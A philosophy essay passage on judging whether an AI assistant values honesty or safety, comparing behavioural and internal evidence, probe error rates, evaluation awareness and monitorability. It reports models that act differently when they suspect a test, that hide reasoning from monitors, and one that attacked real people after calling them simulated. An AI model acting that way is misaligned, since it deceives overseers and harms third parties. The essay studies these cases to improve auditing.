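Once we know D, learning I doesn't change how likely V is. Statisticians say that D screens off I from V. On this view, D already settles whether the assistant values honesty, doesn't value it, or is an in-between case.

On the layer account, the equation can fail for at least one internal fact, R, which is whether the assistant has a state that represents honesty as valuable. The layer theorist accepts a different equation,

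P(V | D, R) = P(V | R),

just as finding the parasite settles whether a patient has malaria, whatever the temperature chart looks like. Because R is partly a matter of the state's role, establishing it involves learning some of the assistant's dispositions. It doesn't involve learning all of them.

Someone who isn't a superficialist could still accept the superficialist's equation if they think anything with the whole pattern of dispositions must also have the representation. To see what the two views disagree about, we need a case where a model has the dispositions without the representation, or the reverse.

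### Two models with the same dispositions

Imagine two assistants, Alder and Birch. Both warn customers about fires, even when it costs them a sale. Both correct their own mistakes, notice dangers nobody has mentioned, and move a battery away from a crib when they plan a nursery. Inside Alder, a single state represents customers' safety as valuable and guides all of this. Birch has no such state. It stores records of what careful advisers did in millions of situations and decides what to do next by comparing the present situation with them.

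A superficialist has to say that Birch values* safety exactly as much as Alder does, while a layer theorist can say that only Alder values it. Many people will probably side with the layer theorist, but the example may be misleading them. We would expect a real system like Birch to fail as soon as a customer asked about something unlike anything in its records. The example rules this out, because Birch has all of Alder's dispositions, but it is hard to stop expecting the failure.

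A better argument for the layer theorist is that Birch's warnings have no common reason behind them. Alder warns people because their safety matters to it, whereas Birch just does what the records suggest in each case. The superficialist can answer that Birch would give safety as its reason, would drop the warning if someone showed that the battery was harmless, and would extend its concern to a new product for the same reason, which is much of what we mean by acting for a reason. I don't think either side can use this case to convince the other, since each relies on its own account of what "because" requires.

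"Every disposition" also needs a limit. If an engineer deleted one direction from Alder's activations, Alder might stop warning people. The same deletion would have no effect on Birch, so the two differ in how they would respond to internal edits. A superficialist has to leave responses to such edits, and to steering vectors, out of the profile. Otherwise, any internal difference would count as a surface difference. The two might also change in different ways if the company retrained them. An engineer planning to retrain them would want to know which model was which, but that difference concerns what they will value later, not what they value now.

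### A hundred honest answers

Nobody has the complete profile of any real model. Developers have a sample of its behavior, much of it from tests, and a superficialist can use internal evidence to estimate the rest.

Say a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is honest only under test, meaning that it tells the truth when it recognizes a test and otherwise lies whenever lying helps. The remaining 90% is the chance that it is honest throughout. The developer asks it a hundred questions that give it some incentive to lie, and it tells the truth every time. Bayes's rule for updating on evidence is easiest to use with odds:

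new odds = old odds × P(evidence | honest only under test) / P(evidence | honest throughout)

If the model recognizes every test, it is certain to give a hundred honest answers whichever kind it is. The fraction is then 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9, even after a thousand honest answers.

Now the developer uses a probe that flags 90% of models that are honest only under test (its hit rate) and 10% of models that are honest throughout (its false-alarm rate). It flags this model. The fraction is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds become 9 to 9, and the probability that the model is honest only under test rises from 10% to 50%. Among 1,000 such models, 100 are honest only under test, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 honest ones, so half of the flagged models are honest throughout.

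One reading from a fairly ordinary instrument is therefore more informative than any number of test answers could be. But it still leaves the developer with even odds, and the result depends heavily on the error rates.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability if the probe flags the model | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 10% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 91% | 1.1% |
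| 60% | 10% | 40% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.2% | 50% |

When serious problems are rare, the probability that a flag is correct depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% raises that probability to 91%, whereas raising the hit rate from 90% to 99% hardly changes it. The hit rate matters more when the probe doesn't raise a flag. The last row describes a probe whose output is reversed, which aliasing can cause. A developer who believed the advertised rates would think its flag meant a 50% chance of a serious problem, when the chance is actually about 1%.

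The developer also can't be sure of the error rates. Measuring them requires models known to be honest only under test, which people would normally have to build deliberately. A model that became that way by accident could look different inside. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the probe works as advertised on this model and that it is useless, flagging half of all models at random. The chance of a flag is then 70% for a model that is honest only under test and 30% for one that is honest throughout, so a flag raises the probability that the model is honest only under test to just 21%. Running the same probe again doesn't help much. Two flags would raise it to 90% if the probe worked as advertised and its errors were independent, but a probe that detects something other than truth will usually make the same mistake twice.

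The claim that honest test answers are worthless is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the model fails to recognize 4% of tests, at random, and lies in each of those. It would have only a 1.7% chance of completing a hundred tests without lying, and a clean record would lower the developer's 10% to about 0.2%. If it lied in only one in twenty of the tests it failed to recognize, because it usually had little to gain by lying, a clean record would lower the 10% only to 8.3%. Tests also tend to resemble each other, so a model that recognizes one may well recognize them all. This suggests that a few tests that the model mistakes for real use, and that give it a real incentive to lie, are more informative than hundreds of ordinary ones.

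This arithmetic doesn't depend on a theory of valuing. A superficialist treats the flag as evidence of what the model would do if it thought nobody was checking, while a layer theorist may treat it as evidence that the model has no state representing honesty as valuable. Both can start from the same prior, use the same error rates and recommend the same precautions.

### How often models suspect a test

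Current models are close enough to recognizing tests for this to be a practical problem. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes how several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

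The calculation needs the rate at which the model recognizes tests, but the 96% figure measures how often it considered whether it was being tested, which is different from concluding that it was. A model that wondered about this just as often with real customers couldn't save its honesty for tests. It also matters whether the suspicion changes the model's behavior. cheema distinguishes test awareness from "evaluation invariance", which is how far a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may suspect a test but should behave the same either way. If a model were perfectly invariant, a hundred honest test answers would be good evidence about its honesty everywhere, however often it suspected a test.

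Anthropic's measure comes closer to this. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each audit transcript, and a judge scores the internal readings from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that they link test awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 showed such a link in 43% of its transcripts. For earlier models, cheema gives figures of 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5). These figures don't measure which way the awareness pushed the choice. It might make a model more careful, which would make tests too reassuring, or it might make the model reckless because it thinks nothing real is at stake, which would make them too alarming.

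Reading models' written reasoning used to be a partial solution, but it is becoming less reliable because models can do more without writing anything down. In AISI's tests, 凤凰网 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than anticipated.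 AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where bad behavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have changed their priorities partly for this reason. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that their long-term aim had been to understand fully how neural networks work, but they now focus more on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including tools that monitor activations directly. One reason is that more of a model's thinking may not appear in its output. Another is that investigations of bad behavior often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation drove its decision.

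A superficialist can endorse both reasons. An unspoken thought can be part of the surface because it can manifest a cognitive disposition. Asking which features of the situation drove a decision is more or less the same as asking what the model would have done without them.

### Perfect access to what?

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers wants researchers to interpret both a model's mechanisms and its behavior in terms of beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. He connects this to a debate from the 1970s. David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means by his words if we knew every physical fact about him. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem but allowed himself only facts about Karl's behavior.

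Engineers are nearly in Lewis's position with a language model, because they have all of its weights. A superficialist who sets experience aside could work on either Lewis's or Davidson's version of the problem. For the superficialist, Karl's dispositions determine his values, and the physical facts about him determine his dispositions, so those facts indirectly determine his values too. A layer theorist needs Lewis's version, because Davidson's would make Alder and Birch impossible to tell apart.

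Chalmers's main goal is what he calls thought logging, a running record of all the most relevant attitudes in an AI system. The log would have to distinguish *Kill humans* from *Don't kill humans*, which a list of active concepts can't do, and it would have to distinguish a goal from a belief with the same content. Such a log would be extremely useful on either theory of valuing. But it would cover only what happened, not how the system would respond in situations it hadn't faced. Similarly, if a man kept a truthful diary for a year in which nothing tempted him to lie, we wouldn't learn much from it about how he would handle temptation.

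Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more optimistic about internal evidence. Friedman and Duede quote them as saying that behavioral evidence is much more limited for language models than for humans, but that we have "perfect internal access" to the models. We do have perfect access to the numbers inside a model, but that is different from knowing what they mean.

Evidence of what a model represents can fail to show what it values, as one of Goldstein and Levinstein's own examples illustrates. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, they could then tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This is excellent evidence about how the model represents the board, but no evidence about whether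 it would like black to win, because a player trying to lose needs the same picture of the board as a player trying to win. Friedman and Duede add that even this picture depends on the categories researchers use, since probes for "black" and "white" gave very different results from probes that classified squares by whose turn it was.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that internal representations aren't enough for a mind, because beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act. They find the evidence for such dispositions suggestive in games but inconclusive overall. So their remark about access concerns only one of these two requirements. The contrast with humans also seems overstated, because engineers can restart a model from the same point thousands of times and change one sentence each time, which nobody can do with a person. But engineers often lack examples of how the model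 behaves when it doesn't treat the situation as a test.

### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behavior across many contexts. Their best argument for this draws on the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. In the sense they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman, accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, an electrician treats every wire as live until she has tested it, even though she believes most of them aren't.

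A probe could easily miss the difference between believing something and accepting it, because both states affect what a system does next, can turn up across many subjects, and have to be roughly consistent with other states of the same kind. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, whereas what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. If the electrician were only drawing a diagram of the wiring, she would stop treating the wires as live.

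The battery assistant's hospital plan suggested that it believes* the battery is dangerous, but it might only have accepted this as a precaution, as a careful planner would for any large battery in a hospital. To check, the engineer should change the stakes and keep the evidence the same, such as by asking the assistant to place the battery in an empty concrete shed, or to estimate how many units out of a thousand will catch fire. If it still expects several fires, it probably believes the risk is real. The engineer should then keep the stakes the same and change the evidence. If a convincing report that the company has fixed the fault doesn't change the hospital plan, the assistant was probably just being cautious.

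The distinction between accepting a claim and believing it matters for judging honesty. If someone accepts that a battery is dangerous but doesn't believe it, she isn't lying when she tells a customer that it is safe.

Friedman and Duede doubt that probing is fine-grained enough to detect acceptance, and say that designing the right dataset would be a research task in itself. That is fair, but von Klinski and colleagues faced a similar problem when existing probes confused truth with compliance, and they reduced it by training on cases where the two differed. Researchers could do the same here with cases where a model accepts a claim without believing it. They would first have to find those cases from behavior, so Friedman and Duede would be right about where to start, but not necessarily about which evidence should count for more afterwards. People first built thermometers to match what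 they could feel and whether water froze or boiled, but they now trust a thermometer over their hand.

Cappelen and Dever also start from what models do, arguing that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Goldstein and Levinstein contrast this with their own approach of checking models against existing theories. According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever use a list of typical features of desire and require a system to have enough of them. These include acting to bring about what one desires, believing it to be good, taking pleasure when it seems to come true, and having one's attention caught by information about it. The list resembles a dispositional stereotype, and a superficialist would accept most of it.

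Friedman and Duede point out that researchers could check many of these features just by giving a model options and seeing what it does. They conclude that even perfect internal access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether a model has desires. That seems right about whether a model has any desires, but it is less persuasive about *which* desires it has if the model has a reason to hide them. The model can then choose the options it expects the researchers to prefer.

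### Inferring beliefs from choices

Two recent projects show how much researchers can learn without looking inside a model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could predict everything a model does about an uncertain question. They used 500 cases from each of three areas. The model judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, predicted the results of social science experiments, and read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf.

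For each case, they prompted the model in 16 different ways. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, and some of these specified how bad each kind of mistake would be or offered a bet at certain odds. Smolin and Wilder then looked for a number z between 0 and 1, the model's inferred degree of belief, that would account for all the responses to a case. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

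odds of acting = c × (z / (1 − z))^b,

where c and b are constants fitted to each prompt. (They write this with logarithms, but it comes to the same thing.) Suppose the prompt says that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as an unnecessary test. Someone who simply minimized the expected harm would test any patient with more than a one-in-three chance of being sick. With b = 2 and c = 4, a model with z = 1/3 tests the patient half the time, since 4 × (1/2)² = 1. If z is 1/2, the odds are 4 to 1 and it tests 80% of the time. If z is 1/5, it tests 20% of the time. A larger b makes the switch from one decision to the other more abrupt.

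They inferred z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of instruction, and even whole subject areas, that the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula. Letting z be two numbers instead of one made no detectable difference. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

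This is almost a direct test of whether models have stable beliefs* about such questions, and the capable models do well. The probabilities the models stated were also fairly good measures of z, which eases the worry that a model's stated confidence is just talk. But z isn't always a lasting feature of a model. When Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while and then split the conversation into several continuations, they found that its beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned. So it can matter whether we are asking about the underlying model or one particular run of it.

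The study doesn't measure values, because the prompts told the models what to care about. The method could be adapted by not telling the model how bad each kind of mistake is and seeing where it sets its own threshold. If the battery assistant starts to warn customers once it estimates the risk of fire at more than 2%, it is acting as if an unwarned fire were 49 times as bad as an unnecessary warning (0.98/0.02 = 49). A superficialist would count a stable threshold like this as a real part of valuing safety. But the threshold would only have been observed in tests, and a model could set it low to seem careful for as long as it judged that it was being tested.

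### Values in real conversations

Anthropic has studied behavior outside of tests. In April 2025, Huang, Durmus and colleagues identified 3,307 values in Claude's conversations with users, where a value is any normative consideration that a response states or demonstrates. Because that is too many to compare one by one, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, groups them into 339 and looks for patterns in 309,815 conversations. These conversations were split equally among three models and 20 languages, and all involved requests without a single right answer, such as whether to take a new job. Claude itself labeled each value as present or absent, and the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.

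Four axes accounted for 15% of the variation. They run from deference to caution, from warmth to rigor, from depth to brevity, and from candor to execution, which means producing a polished and confident answer. Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution (by 0.24 standard deviations) and depth (0.23), while Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward warmth (0.17) and deference (0.14). Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so someone who asks for feedback on a business plan in Hindi may come away with a better opinion of it than someone who asks about the same plan in Russian.

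This evidence has the great advantage of coming from ordinary use, where models seem to suspect a test much less often. But these conversations show little about what Claude would give up for a value, since a reply can express honesty when being honest requires no sacrifice. The labels also come from a Claude model, which may make some of the same mistakes as the models it is judging. A reply toward the execution end of the last axis shows less concern with Claude's own uncertainty, but it isn't dishonest.

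The differences between languages are the most interesting result for a superficialist. People can value something and still show it more in some situations than in others, as someone who values both kindness and accuracy will show more kindness at a funeral and more accuracy in a tax office. But the language of a business plan is no reason to care less about its quality. If Claude's standards really drop in Hindi, that counts a little against its valuing* rigor, but not if it applies the same standards and only phrases its criticism more gently, as local custom may require. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable. The shifts between languages are small compared with the differences between conversations.

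### When words, actions and internals disagree

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was a particularly clear case.

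A superficialist should be suspicious of the excuse that the model's values might be fine because it sincerely but falsely believed nobody would get hurt. How someone forms such a belief is part of what shows whether they care. A person who valued strangers' safety would want a very good reason before concluding that the strangers were imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This makes sense for a layer theorist too, since a state that represented people's safety as valuable but gave way to any bad argument would barely play the role of a value.

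If the battery assistant's statements, its behavior and the probe's results don't match, I think the auditor's report should describe the mismatch rather than average it into a single honesty score. With invented numbers, the report might read as follows.

> The assistant told the truth about the risk of fire in 198 of 200 conversations without a sales target and in 70 of 200 with one. It planned around the risk in 46 of 50 building plans, with or without a target, and dropped the precautions when we gave it evidence of a repair. A probe flagged 118 of the 130 false reassurances and 10% of true answers given under the same instructions. The assistant believes* that the battery is dangerous. It has part of the pattern for valuing* honesty but lacks the part that should hold up when an operator wants a sale. We did not test it in conversations it was likely to mistake for real ones.

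The false-alarm rate has to be reported because a count of flags can't be interpreted without it. If the probe had flagged 21 of 200 answers, we would expect about as many flags from a model that never lied.

The last sentence separates an unknown answer from an intermediate one. The auditor knows how the assistant behaves with and without a sales target, so more evidence about those two situations won't turn "partly" into "yes" or "no". The auditor doesn't know what the assistant does when it is sure nobody is testing it, and the right way to report that is as a probability, along with the evidence that would change it. A 50% probability that the assistant is honest only under test would express the auditor's uncertainty, not a degree of honesty.

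If the actions are bad and the internal readings are good, the actions should come first in the report. Suppose a probe finds a strong representation of honesty as valuable in an assistant that keeps lying to customers. A company deciding whether to let the assistant talk to customers needs to know that it lies, even if a layer theorist might say that it still values honesty, as the depressed Barak may still value his partnership. The reading is useful as a hint that something removable, such as the sales target, is keeping the assistant from acting honestly, and the auditor can test that by removing it.

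The reverse case, in which an assistant behaves well in every test but a probe with a decent record keeps flagging it, is harder. On either theory, the auditor should report the flag, estimate the probability that it is correct, allowing for the probe's errors, and look for situations in which what the probe detects would affect the assistant's behavior. The theories lead to different recommendations only if those searches keep finding nothing. As realistic tests accumulate, including some that offer real temptations and that the assistant cannot recognize as tests, a superficialist should worry less about the flag and would eventually treat it as a curious fact about the model's internals, while a layer theorist would still want to know what the probe had found.
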